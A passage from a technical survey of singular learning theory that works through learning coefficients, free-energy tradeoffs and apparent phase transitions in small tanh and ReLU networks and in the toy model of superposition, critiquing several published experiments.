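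This count covers only one family of solutions, so by itself it proves only that the formula is an upper bound on λ. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, obtains the same bound through changes of coordinates and confirms that, with one input, it equals the exact value Aoyagi published in 2009. Kurumadani describes the bound as a shopping problem. For this network, the items cost 1, 3, 5 and so on, with one item at each price, and 2λ is the number of items a budget of H can buy, counting fractions. A budget of 9 buys exactly three items, so a network with nine hidden units has λ = 3/2.

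The last column of the table gives the coefficient when the true function is a single tanh unit.

| Units H | Parameters | Half the parameters | λ, zero truth | λ, one-unit truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 14 | 7 | 1.30 | 2.13 |
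| 8 | 16 | 8 | 1.40 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 1.50 | 2.38 |

Spare units add very little to the free energy. When the true function is zero, going from eight units to nine adds 0.1 log n, which is about 0.7 at n = 1,000. The Bayesian information criterion would add log n, or 6.9. For a large number of units H, the coefficient of log n in the free energy grows only like ½√H.

The small λ depends on the activation function. The power series of tanh has only odd terms, so the order of successive terms rises quickly. The series of eˣ − 1 has a term of every order, and nine units with this activation have λ = 1.875. With several inputs, Kurumadani's formula is only an upper bound in general. For a square linear network of width d and a true function of zero, it gives d²/2, while the exact value is about 3d²/8.

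### Spare units next to a real one

When the true function contains a unit, a spare unit can copy it. Suppose the network has two units, the true function is a*·tanh(b*x), and both incoming weights are close to b*. The data fix the total outgoing weight and the average of the incoming weights, weighted by the outgoing ones, and these two constraints contribute 1 to λ. The remaining term is the spread a₁a₂(b₁ − b₂)²/a*, which is like the extra variance of two nearly coinciding mixture components. The loss is quartic in b₁ − b₂, which adds 1/4, so λ is 5/4. If the spare unit is silent instead, λ is 3/2, so the odds in favor of a copy grow like n^(1/4), up to logarithms.

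The resemblance to mixtures comes from a shared type of singularity. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) lists both normal mixtures and three-layer networks as models with Vandermonde-type singularities.

For a network with one output, Kurumadani finds that the copying solution has a coefficient no larger than that of the silent solution for up to nine spare units. With ten or more, the silent solution, in which the spare units have small incoming weights, has the lower coefficient. Spare units may therefore behave differently in a large overfitted network than in a small one.

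### A weak tanh unit

Suppose the true function is 0.2·tanh(x), with standard normal inputs and unit noise, and the network has one hidden unit. The mean of tanh² under this input distribution is 0.394, so the zero function has an excess loss of ½ · 0.04 · 0.394 ≈ 0.0079. With λ = ½ for the no-unit description and λ = 1 for the one-unit description, the critical sample size solves n/log n = 0.5/0.0079, which gives n ≈ 376. Including the log log n term, which arises because the parameters that give the zero function form two crossing lines, raises this to n ≈ 647.

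Neither number marks a real jump, because the no-unit description is a saddle, like the lower-rank solutions of a linear network. The loss falls steadily along a path from the zero function to the true one, so no barrier separates the two descriptions. The next table shows how the posterior moves along this path, using the expected loss and independent standard normal priors on a and b. The strength of a fitted function is the coefficient of the closest multiple of tanh(x), and the true strength is 0.2.

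| n | Posterior share with strength below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 400 | 16% |
| 900 | 5% |

The share falls gradually through both predicted crossings. If b were fixed at 1, the posterior standard deviation of the strength would be about 0.08 at n = 376 and 0.06 at n = 647, so a strength of 0.2 becomes distinguishable from zero only slowly as n grows.

A model with no parameters and a separate model with a single tanh unit are two distinct candidates. Their coefficients are 0 and 1, which puts the crossing at n ≈ 856. Integrating numerically over a and b, with the same priors, puts it at about 250.

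The formula is off by more than a factor of three because it assumes that the data determine both parameters, but at these sample sizes they mostly determine one. The best straight line through the origin has an excess loss of only 0.00055, so the expected log-likelihood ratio between the line and the true curve does not reach 1 until n ≈ 1,800. Before then, a large a with a small b fits about as well as the true values. The coefficient of 1 describes only much larger samples. In the numerical integration, the complexity part of the one-unit model's free energy rises by 0.58 per unit of log n between n = 100 and n = 400, and by 0.68 between 400 and 900.

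### Varying the temperature in three small models

Changing the temperature is another way to look for a transition in the number of units. In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Sean Plummer uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to follow the posterior as the inverse temperature β increases over several orders of magnitude. Plummer tracks an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. Its susceptibility, χ, is β times its posterior variance.

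| Model | Order parameter | Change as β rises |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal components with equal weights and means μ and −μ | Posterior mean of \|μ\| | Posterior concentrates on a nonzero separation |
| Reduced-rank regression | Second singular value of the coefficient matrix | Falls toward zero |
| Two-layer network with ten hidden units | Effective number of active units | Falls |

The susceptibility peaks in all three experiments, and Plummer takes each peak as a sign of a transition. The third quantity in each experiment is the complexity term of the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), an estimate of prediction error. This term is the sum of the posterior variances of each data point's log-likelihood, and it falls as β rises.

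The network has one input, and each of its units has a bias. A fixed "teacher" network generates the data. Each unit gets a score sⱼ = |aⱼ||wⱼ|, the product of the sizes of its outgoing and incoming weights, and the effective number of active units is

N_eff = (Σ sⱼ)² / Σ sⱼ².

N_eff is 10 when ten scores are equal and 1 when only one score is nonzero. It can exceed the number of units the function needs. Splitting a unit into two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight, raises N_eff from 1 to 2 without changing the function. Two units that cancel exactly also count as 2, although they contribute nothing to the output. N_eff therefore conflicts with the paper's own requirement that an order parameter depend only on the distribution the model predicts. The choice of measure matters because small tanh networks that need only one unit tend to duplicate it rather than leave the extra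 units inactive. N_eff is also misleading at low β, since ten units with independent standard normal weights have an N_eff of only about 5.

Plummer describes the change in the mixture as symmetry breaking, in which the posterior settles on one of two mirror-image modes. However, μ and −μ give the same distribution, so under a symmetric prior the exact posterior gives them equal probability at every β. If samples stay on one side, the chain has failed to cross to the other. Since |μ| is the same in both modes, its fluctuations are better interpreted as the two components moving apart from a common mean.

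### What a susceptibility peak can show

The variance of the order parameter peaks when two phases compete. If the order parameter has one value in phase A and another in phase B, its variance is largest when each phase holds half the posterior. But the variance can also peak without competition between phases.

Consider a normal distribution with unknown mean θ, known unit variance and a standard normal prior, and suppose the sample mean is zero. This is a regular model with one parameter. At inverse temperature β, the posterior of θ is a single bell curve with variance 1/(1 + βn). Take θ² as the order parameter. Its mean, 1/(1 + βn), falls toward zero as β rises, and its susceptibility is

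χ = 2β/(1 + βn)²,

which peaks at β = 1/n. The WAIC term falls throughout. The model therefore reproduces the collapse, the peak and the decline in predictive variance with no change of phase at all. The peak marks the point where the data and the prior contribute equally to the precision of θ.

The decline in the WAIC term is also weak evidence because the term falls like 1/β whether or not units collapse. This follows from Watanabe's theory, in which β times the term tends to twice the singular fluctuation, a constant in a regular model.

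To tell a jump from a gradual change, an experimenter could plot the distribution of the order parameter at the peak. Two separate humps, rather than a single moving one, would support a first-order transition. Repeating the experiment at several sample sizes would show whether the change gets sharper as the sample grows. Plummer's paper does not report sample sizes or priors, and it calls the experiments illustrative. In physics, a transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, warns that this limit may not exist for networks with complex singularities, so the analogy with physical phase transitions may remain imperfect even in larger experiments.

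The variance of the total log-likelihood is easier to interpret because theory predicts its behavior when there is no transition. When β is proportional to 1/log n, the leading term of this variance is λ/β² (Imai, 2019, *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*), so multiplying the variance by β² estimates λ. Imai tests this on the overfitted two-component normal mixture, for which λ = ¾. Over 1,000 simulations at each sample size, the average estimate is 0.835 at n = 50 and 0.764 at n = 1,000. The estimate from a single dataset has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

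For the weak tanh unit, an accurate estimate of this kind should move toward 1 as n grows, indicating how many parameters the data have begun to determine. It would not give a critical sample size, because there is none within the one-unit network. The standard deviation is 0.14 per dataset, so following the rise would take many simulated datasets.

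## Simulated transitions in two-layer ReLU networks

The function ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. A hidden unit with this activation is switched off on one side of a straight line, so it can be redundant in a way that a tanh unit can't: it can be off for every input that occurs. In a 2021 master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Liam Carroll, who also wrote the essay with the one-parameter wells discussed earlier, simulated the posterior of small ReLU networks while varying the true function. The networks take two inputs x = (x₁, x₂) and compute

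f(x) = c + Σ qᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Unit i has two incoming weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an outgoing weight qᵢ, so a network with H units has 4H + 1 parameters. The line wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0 is the unit's activation boundary. The inputs are uniform on the square [−1, 1]².

### Symmetries of the network

Two symmetries hold at every parameter. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weight by α leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). Swapping two units also leaves the function unchanged. The scaling symmetry alone makes the model singular everywhere, since the function is always constant along some direction, and the data can therefore determine at most three of a unit's four parameters.

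Neither the permutation symmetry nor the scaling symmetry distinguishes one solution from another. Murfet, who supervised the thesis, calls the scaling of ReLU units one of the "boring generic symmetries" in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024). The symmetries that matter for phases are those that only some parameters have. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick make the same distinction for deeper networks in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, where some networks have only the permutation and scaling symmetries while others have additional hidden ones.

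Carroll's networks have two symmetries that depend on the true function, one of which arises when the model has more units than that function needs. Carroll shows that each spare unit is then either degenerate, meaning its weights contribute no slope, or shares an activation boundary with another unit, and the two slopes add up to the right total.

The other symmetry reverses the direction in which units switch on. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Applying this to every unit and adding up gives

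Σ qᵢ·ReLU(zᵢ) = Σ qᵢ·ReLU(−zᵢ) + Σ qᵢzᵢ, with zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ.

If the weighted slopes qᵢwᵢ sum to zero, the last sum is a constant, which the network can absorb into c. For example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 and ReLU(−x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1) are the same function of one input x. Between −1 and 1, both units are off in the first network, while in the second both are on and their slopes cancel.

The thesis proves that these four symmetries are the only ones if the inputs range over the whole plane. Carroll notes that there are more on a bounded square but does not pursue them. A unit is off on the entire square if |w₁| + |w₂| + b ≤ 0, where w₁ and w₂ are its two incoming weights, and its outgoing weight can then take any value. With independent standard normal priors, the probability of this is about 11%. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a paper on sampling the posteriors of neural networks,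 points out that such inactive regions do not affect the training objective but should still receive posterior probability.

### Complexity when the loss is not analytic

ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss is not an analytic function of the weights and Watanabe's theorem does not apply. In its place Carroll uses an upper bound that Watanabe proved for ReLU networks. Up to a bounded term,

F ≤ n·Lₙ(w₀) + (k/2) log n,

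where w₀ is a true parameter and k is the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function.

The bound holds for this network because the marginal likelihood is at least as large as the integral over any part of the parameter space. One such part is where the k necessary parameters lie within about 1/√n of their true values and every spare unit is off on the whole square. The first condition contributes a factor of n^(−k/2) to the integral, and the second contributes a factor that does not depend on n.

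If the true function needs both units of a two-unit network, k = 9 and the bound has a coefficient of 9/2. If one unit is enough, k = 5 and the coefficient is 5/2. But upper bounds on two free energies do not establish which one is lower, and these coefficients are larger than necessary because they ignore the scaling symmetry.

The volume of near-optimal parameters gives a sharper comparison, since its definition does not require an analytic loss. Each active unit has three effective parameters, two for its slope and one for its position, and the constant c adds one more to the total. The loss around a truth with two distinct units therefore rises in seven directions, so the exponent is 7/2. If the truth is a single unit, the exponent depends on how the second unit is redundant.

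| Second unit in the model | Volume exponent |
|---|---|
| Off on the whole square | 2 |
| Outgoing weight near zero | 5/2 |
| Same activation boundary as the first | 8/3 |

The first unit and c contribute 2 to the learning coefficient in each row. An outgoing weight that must be near zero adds ½. Two units that share a boundary add ⅔, because the loss rises only as the cube of the distance between their boundaries, which can differ in both position and angle. A spare unit that is off everywhere adds nothing, so it has the lowest free energy for large n. The posterior odds of a spare unit with a tiny outgoing weight over one with a shared boundary grow only as n^(1/6).

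### Two units that become one

In the first experiment the model has two units, and the true function is

ReLU(cos θ·x₁ + sin θ·x₂ − ⅓) + ReLU(−cos θ·x₁ + sin θ·x₂ − ⅓).

As θ rises from 0 to π/2 ≈ 1.57, the two weight vectors start out pointing in opposite directions and rotate until they coincide. At θ = π/2 the function is 2·ReLU(x₂ − ⅓), which a single unit can compute.

To remove the scaling symmetry, Carroll describes each unit by its effective weight, |qᵢ|wᵢ, and defines the phases by the lengths of these weights. For a small tolerance ε, a draw belongs to the non-degenerate phase if both lengths are within ε of 1, and to the degenerate phase if one is within ε of 0 and the other within ε of 2. These regions are annuli in the plane of effective weights. Draws in neither phase form a remainder.

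All parameters have independent standard normal priors. For each value of θ, Carroll ran four trials of NUTS with 20,000 samples each and plotted the fraction of draws in each phase. The degenerate phase overtook the non-degenerate one at θ ≈ 1.26. At θ = π/2, where both phases contain true parameters, the non-degenerate phase had very little posterior mass. The fraction of draws in neither phase rose at intermediate angles, which Carroll attributes to the fixed annuli.

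Between 1.26 and π/2 the posterior therefore favors a phase that cannot compute the true function exactly. The tradeoff between loss and complexity is the same as before, but here the loss gap changes instead of n. Replacing the two units with one creates an error only in the wedges between their activation boundaries. Both the width of a wedge and the error inside it are proportional to the remaining angle φ = π/2 − θ, so the mean squared error shrinks roughly like φ³. The next table gives the excess loss of the best single unit, assuming unit-variance noise, and the resulting critical sample sizes. One column of sample sizes uses the difference between the volume exponents, 7/2 − 2 = 3/2, and the other uses the difference between the coefficients in Watanabe's bound, 9/2 − 5/2 = 2.

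| θ | Excess loss of the best single unit | Critical n, difference 3/2 | Critical n, difference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0022 | 5,900 | 8,200 |
| 1.26 | 0.00082 | 18,000 | 25,000 |
| 1.40 | 0.00017 | 100,000 | 140,000 |

The angle 1.26 thus depends on the sample size as well as the network. The switch moves toward π/2 with more data, and halving φ takes about eight times as much data, before adjusting for the logarithm. Under the formula, the switch at n = 1,000 would be well below θ = 1.10.

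The annuli can also make the degenerate phase appear to take over at a larger angle. At θ = 1.26 the best single unit has an effective weight of length 1.66, not 2, because a shallower slope that starts earlier fits the wedges better. At θ = 1.40 its length is about 1.90. With a small ε, draws near the best one-unit function therefore fall outside the degenerate phase and are counted in the remainder until θ is close to π/2. Draws in which a unit is off on the whole square but has a long effective weight are also counted in the remainder.

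The effective weight also discards the sign of the outgoing weight. Carroll argues that this is harmless because the true outgoing weights are positive, so any draw with a negative one fits badly and will be removed as an outlier. But a draw with a negative outgoing weight can fit perfectly at θ = π/2, where 3·ReLU(x₂ − ⅓) − ReLU(x₂ − ⅓) is exactly the true function. A unit that is off everywhere can also have an outgoing weight of either sign without affecting the fit.

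### Is the switch a jump?

Carroll calls this a first-order transition, and has described such configurations as local minima of the loss for every θ. That is not generally true of the degenerate one. When the network uses the best single unit and the second unit's outgoing weight is zero, the second unit's incoming weights and bias can take any values without changing the function. If θ is below π/2, some error remains. Because sums of ReLU units can approximate any continuous function on the square, some choice of these parameters makes the second unit correlate with the error, and a small outgoing weight of the right sign then lowers the loss. Therefore, as in the linear and tanh networks, no loss barrier traps the network at the one-unit solution.

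Here, unlike in those networks, a ReLU unit that is off on the whole square can move in every direction without affecting the loss, so the one-unit solution includes a flat region of positive volume. The posterior could still have two humps, one over this large region and one around the more accurate two-unit solution, with few draws in between. The fractions of draws in two annuli cannot show whether it does, but a histogram of the shorter effective weight near θ = 1.26 would, just as a histogram near that value would for the susceptibility peaks.

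A simpler example from Carroll shows that degenerate solutions gain little when the outgoing weights are fixed. The true function is ReLU(x), with one input, and the model is ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x). Every pair of non-negative weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 is exact, and one unit is degenerate at each end of this segment. With a suitable range of inputs, the excess loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² when both weights are positive and w₁² + (w₂ − 1)² when only w₁ is negative. Carroll notes that the valley is slightly wider at its ends and suggests that the posterior is denser there.

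With a flat prior, the integral over the valley between the ends is √(π/n), and the two ends together add π/n. At n = 100 the ends contain about 15% of the posterior, and their share shrinks like 1/√n. For large n the posterior spreads evenly along the segment, so degenerate units have no lasting advantage in this example. In the full network, their advantage comes from the weights that stop affecting the output once a unit is silent.

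### Reversing three units

In the second experiment, the model and the true network each have three units. The true weight vectors have directions 60°, 180° and 300°, every bias is −⅓, and every outgoing weight is 1. The vector at 180° has length ϑ, which Carroll varies from 1 to 3, and the other two have length 1.

At ϑ = 1 the three vectors sum to zero, so reversing them and setting the biases to +⅓ and c to −1 gives the same function. All units are off in a central triangle in the original arrangement, whereas in the reversed one they are all on there and their slopes cancel. Carroll now calls the reversed arrangement the weight-cancellation phase. The thesis called it "weight annihilation", but the weights sum to zero in both arrangements. To count the draws in each phase, Carroll places small balls around the expected positions of the three effective weights, allowing for permutations.

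At ϑ = 1 the posterior favored the original arrangement, although the reversed one is equally accurate. The weight-cancellation phase did not have the larger share of the posterior at any ϑ, so no first-order transition occurred. Its share fell to zero at ϑ ≈ 2. Carroll calls this a second-order transition because a phase disappears without swapping rank with another.

The evidence that the phase disappears is weaker than the label suggests. In 80,000 draws, a phase whose free energy is more than about 11 above the other's is expected to appear less than once. The reversed arrangement may still be a local minimum at ϑ = 2, as Carroll's description of these configurations implies. Its error grows with ϑ, so its share of the draws falls gradually, and the ϑ at which it last appears depends on the sample size and the number of draws. Showing a second-order transition in the loss itself would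 require following the minimum as ϑ changes and finding where it merges with something else or stops being a minimum.

Carroll suspected that the two arrangements have the same learning coefficient and differ only in smaller terms, but called this speculative. Counting directions supports this. Each arrangement has three active units with three effective parameters each, plus c, and the loss rises quadratically in all ten directions, so both have a learning coefficient of 5. Since their losses are also equal, the posterior odds depend only on the bounded terms, and more data would not make either arrangement dominate the posterior.

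These terms can be calculated in the one-input example of a reversal, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2. Suppose the inputs are uniform between −a and a, with a > 1, and the prior is flat near both solutions. The two arrangements respond to small changes in the weights in the same way outside the interval from −1 to 1. Inside it, a mismatch between the slopes of the two units creates an error only in the arrangement where both units are on. Its well is narrower, and the odds against it, averaged over sampling noise in the logarithm of the likelihood, are

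√(1 + 16/(a − 1)³).

This is 4.1 to 1 at a = 2, 1.7 to 1 at a = 3 and 1.1 to 1 at a = 5, whatever the sample size. In the thesis, Carroll similarly concluded from a separate calculation that the error in the inner region largely decides which arrangement the posterior favors, and that this error matters less when the range of inputs is wider. The prior also has an effect. In the three-unit experiment, the reversed arrangement needs c = −1 instead of 0, which multiplies its prior density by e^(−½) ≈ 0.61.

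### The prior and the sampler

The standard normal prior favors small weights, which might explain why the posterior in the first experiment prefers a silent unit. Carroll considers this explanation reasonable but reports that the preference persisted under a wider prior. Those runs were unreliable because some chains became unstable and produced samples with very high loss, a sign that they had not converged to the posterior. Carroll did not pursue them further.

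The prior's effect can be estimated without sampling. At θ = π/2, the most probable parameters for one active unit have exactly the same prior density as those for two equal units. This is because the smallest possible sum of squares of a unit's parameters is twice the length of the vector formed by its effective weight and bias, and the single unit's vector must be as long as the two equal units' vectors combined. The prior therefore favors one active unit through volume rather than higher peak density, since a silent unit can have many different weights.

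A wider prior should strengthen this preference. The 11% chance that a unit is off on the whole square does not depend on the prior's width, because only the ratios of the incoming weights and the bias matter, but the chance that an active unit has nearly the right effective weight falls as the prior widens. Increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the free energy of two equal units by about 5 relative to one active and one silent unit. Carroll's observation under the wider prior therefore agrees with what the exact posterior should do, although the chains were not reliable.

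ReLU networks are also difficult to sample. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (Dinh, Ho and Nguyen, 2024) analyses the leapfrog method, which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo normally uses to simulate a particle's path in small steps. With a smooth activation function, the error of one step is proportional to the cube of the step size, but the kinks in ReLU make it proportional to the step size. The sampler then rejects more proposals, which slows its movement between regions but does not change the distribution it samples from. A unit that is off for all the data adds to the difficulty, because the likelihood's gradient with respect to its parameters is zero.

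Carroll's experiments compare posterior fractions rather than measuring free energies or learning coefficients, which were hard to estimate reliably by sampling at the time. If the chains seldom moved between phases, the results from four trials per angle may mainly reflect where the chains started. Measuring the switching angle at several sample sizes would be a stronger test, since the theory predicts how that angle changes with sample size.

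### A phase transition in a wide network

Carroll's phases are specific arrangements of two or three units, whereas *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes the posterior of a two-layer network with hundreds of units by the distribution of a typical unit. Its mean-field theory replaces each unit's interactions with the other units by their average effect, and requires this average to be consistent with the distribution it produces. When the target is a single pattern, such as the parity of a few inputs, the order parameter is the strength of that pattern in the network's output. Below a critical amount of data, or above a critical noise level, the only stable solution has strength zero and the weights follow their prior. With enough data and low enough noise, this solution becomes unstable and the weights align with the target. The strength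 rises abruptly in the theory and in sampled networks with 512 ReLU units, but smoothly in the infinite-width limit, where the units stay at their prior.

The theory predicts the onset fairly well but underestimates how fast the error falls afterwards. The researchers attribute this to a few units that come to specialise in the relevant inputs while most stay near their prior, and they close the gap by giving each input its own adjustable weight variance. Neither version involves a learning coefficient or a count of log n. Their posterior also uses a fixed noise level, rather than the number of data points, to set the weight on the average squared error. More data therefore makes the average more accurate without narrowing the posterior at a fixed error, so their critical data size is not the n of the free energy formula. The noise level is the closer counterpart to n, because lowering it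 increases the weight on the loss, as raising n does in an ordinary posterior.

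## Polygon solutions in the toy model of superposition

For Carroll's ReLU networks, only upper bounds and volume-based estimates of the learning coefficients are known. The toy model of superposition, a small ReLU network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a closed-form loss, and exact learning coefficients are known for several of its solutions. Chen and colleagues later classified many of the model's solutions.

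### Storing more features than dimensions

A network that gives each input feature its own dimension can store only as many features as it has dimensions. Superposition avoids this limit by representing more features than there are neurons, as an article in Transformer Circuits Thread describes it. Because the features share dimensions, their directions overlap, and one feature can show up faintly in the output for another. This does little harm if the two features are rarely present together.

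The toy model compresses c numbers into two and then tries to recover them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has two rows and c columns. Column Wᵢ is a vector in the plane that represents feature i, and lᵢ is its length. The network also has one bias bᵢ per output, for 3c parameters in total. Each input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random, with a strength μ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

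If only feature j is on, with value μ, output i is ReLU(μ·Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ). Output i should be μ when i = j and zero otherwise. When Wᵢ and Wⱼ are less than 90° apart, their inner product is positive, so each feature leaks into the other's output. A negative bias blocks weak leaks, but it also blocks weak signals from the output's own feature.

### The loss in closed form

The loss L is the average of ‖x − f(x)‖². Chen and colleagues assume unit-variance Gaussian noise, for which the negative log-likelihood would be half of this, but they omit the factor of ½. The losses below follow their convention. The factor does not affect learning coefficients, but it matters when L is multiplied by n.

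They prove that L = H/(3c), where H is a sum over the outputs. Consider an output with bias b ≤ 0 and an arrow of length l, and let p be the inner product of its arrow with another feature's arrow. Its contributions to H are as follows.

| Source of error | Contribution to H | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The output's own feature, represented | (1 − l²)² − 3(1 − l²)b + 3b² + b³/l⁴ + b³/l² | l² > −b |
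| The output's own feature, not represented | 1 | l² ≤ −b |
| Interference from another feature | (p + b)³/p | p > −b |

The output for an unrepresented feature is zero, so its squared error is μ², which averages ⅓. This contributes 1 to H because of the 3 in the denominator of H/(3c). The interference term is three times the integral of (pμ + b)² over the strengths μ where the leak pμ exceeds −b. The first row combines the error for strengths below −b/l², where the output is zero, with the error for strengths above it, where the output is l²μ + b.

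If b is positive, the output is also nonzero when unrelated features are on. Each unrelated feature then contributes p² + 3pb + 3b², or −b³/p if p is below −b. The first row keeps only its first three terms.

The 5-gon with c = 6 illustrates the formula. Five arrows of length l = 1.17046 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each with bias −0.28230. The sixth arrow has length zero and a negative bias. Adjacent arrows in the pentagon have an inner product of l²·cos 72° = 1.36998·cos 72° = 0.42335.

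| Step | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Own feature | 0.13688 − 0.31333 + 0.23908 − 0.01199 − 0.01642 | 0.03422 |
| Interference from two neighbors | 2 × (0.42335 − 0.28230)³ / 0.42335 | 0.01326 |
| Five represented features | 5 × (0.03422 + 0.01326) | 0.2374 |
| Sixth feature | not represented | 1 |
| H | | 1.2374 |
| L | H/18 | 0.0687 |

The result to more digits is 0.06874, the value Chen and colleagues report. Nonadjacent arrows are 144° apart and don't interfere. The missing sixth feature accounts for 81% of the loss.

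### Regular polygons

A critical point is a parameter where the gradient of the loss is zero. In a standard k-gon, k of the c arrows have equal length and equal bias and point to the corners of a regular polygon. The other c − k have length zero and negative biases. Chen and colleagues show that the standard k-gon is a critical point for k from 4 to 8 and any c ≥ k.

Symmetry explains most of the result when k = c. Rotating a regular c-gon by 360°/c and relabeling the features changes nothing, so the slope of the loss must be the same at every corner. Reflection rules out a sideways slope. It remains to choose the common length and the common bias so that the loss has no slope in either. Let t = −b/l², the weakest strength at which an output responds to its own feature, and let C = cos(360°/c). If only adjacent features interfere, the two conditions are

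l²·[1 + 2C − 6t + (1 + 2/C)·t²] = 1 − t²

l²·[2 + 4C² − 3(1 + 2C)·t + (1 + 2/C)·t³] = 2(1 − t³).

Chen and colleagues solve an equivalent pair by computer algebra. The cost in the table is the contribution of the k represented features to H. The 4-gon has C = 0, so its solution comes directly from the loss formula.

| k | l | b | Weakest strength t | Cost of k features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
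| 5 | 1.17046 | −0.28230 | 0.21 | 0.23738 |
| 6 | 1.32053 | −0.61814 | 0.35 | 0.86746 |
| 7 | 1.44839 | −0.96691 | 0.46 | 1.74870 |
| 8 | 1.5504 | −1.2912 | 0.54 | 2.77311 |

The 4-gon reproduces its four features perfectly because arrows at 90° or 180° don't interfere, even with zero bias. Larger polygons need lower biases and miss more weak signals. The 8-gon outputs zero for any feature with a strength below about 0.54.

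The values in the last column also determine which polygon has the lowest loss. Adding a corner removes a contribution of 1 to H but increases the contribution from the represented features. This increase is 0.88 from six corners to seven, so the 7-gon has a lower loss than the 6-gon. It is 1.02 from seven to eight, so with eight features the 8-gon has a higher loss (0.1155) than the 7-gon (0.1145), which leaves one feature out.

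### Positive biases and dead corners

The standard polygons have two kinds of variant. In the first, written with a plus sign, some of the unused outputs have a positive bias of 1/(2c). Such an output ignores the input and always returns this bias, which equals the average value of its feature because the feature is on with probability 1/c and has an average strength of ½ when on. This is the best constant to return, and it lowers the loss by 1/(4c²), or 0.0069 for c = 6, so the 5⁺-gon has a loss of 0.06180.

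A configuration with an unused arrow is a critical point only if the arrows of the other features add up to zero, as they do in a regular polygon. Otherwise, lengthening the unused arrow in the direction opposite to their sum lowers the loss immediately.

The second kind, written with a minus sign, occurs only among the known 4-gons. A corner is dead if its bias is so negative that its output never responds, and Chen and colleagues allow any length l with l² < −b there. A 4⁻-gon therefore represents only three features, and its fourth arrow can be so short that only three corners are visible. With c = 6, a 4-gon with σ positive biases and φ dead corners has a loss of

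(2 + φ)/18 − σ/144.

Here σ can be 0, 1 or 2 and φ can be any integer from 0 to 4, which gives 15 variants. With the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, there are 18 known families. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

The two kinds of variant do not always combine freely. If one unused output has a positive bias and another corner is dead, the length of the dead arrow affects whether all the arrows add up to zero. The combination is a critical point only if the dead arrow has length 1 or another free arrow brings the sum back to zero. The paper's definition omits this condition.

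### Counting directions

The learning coefficients of the larger polygons follow from a count. A c-gon has c lengths, c biases and c angles between neighboring arrows. The angles must add up to 360°, which leaves 3c − 1 independent coordinates. The remaining parameter rotates the whole figure and never affects the loss. Chen and colleagues computed the second derivatives at the c-gon for c = 5, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the loss is curved in all 3c − 1 directions. Each direction contributes ½, so

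λ = (3c − 1)/2,

or 7, 8.5, 10 and 11.5.

With c = 6, the network has 18 parameters. The 6-gon has one free direction, the rotation, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The 5-gon has three more, because its sixth bias can take any negative value and its sixth arrow can move a short distance in any direction in the plane without changing any output. The loss rises in the remaining 14 directions, so λ = 7. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that close to a k-gon with k from 5 to 8, H equals c − k plus the H of a network with only k features. H does not depend on the unused parameters there, so these polygons are minimally singular and λ depends on k but not on c.

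The sixth arrow can move freely because the other five outputs have negative biases. Feature 6 leaks into output i only if W₆·Wᵢ exceeds 0.282. If feature 6's own bias is negative enough, its arrow can be up to about 0.24 long when it points at a corner, or 0.30 when it points midway between two corners.

At the 5-gon, the sixth bias can vary freely up to zero. Above zero, with W₆ = 0, the sixth output contributes 1 − 3b₆ + 18b₆² to H. This contribution decreases until b₆ = 1/12, the value at the 5⁺-gon, so there is no barrier between the two solutions. The 5-gon is a large flat region, and H decreases beyond its edge at b₆ = 0, much like the solutions with a silent unit in Carroll's networks.

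At the 5⁺-gon, all three of these parameters are fixed. Changing the bias raises the loss, and an arrow of length r adds about 1.67r² to H if the other parameters are held constant. The Hessian has 17 positive eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue from the rotation, so λ is 8.5, as at the 6-gon.

| Solution at c = 6 | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
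| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The 5-gon and the 6-gon satisfy the condition for a first-order transition because the 6-gon has a lower loss and a higher coefficient λ. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the 6-gon but a higher loss, so on these two terms alone it never has the lowest free energy. With eight features, the 8-gon has a higher loss and a higher λ than the 7-gon, so it cannot overtake the 7-gon on these terms either.

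The last column shows how well sampling recovers known values. Chen and colleagues ran ten SGLD chains of 10,000 steps from each critical point, with a dataset of 5,000 points and a step size chosen by hand. All three estimates are 6 to 17% too high, but each is within about one standard deviation of the exact value.

### Polygons with more than eight corners

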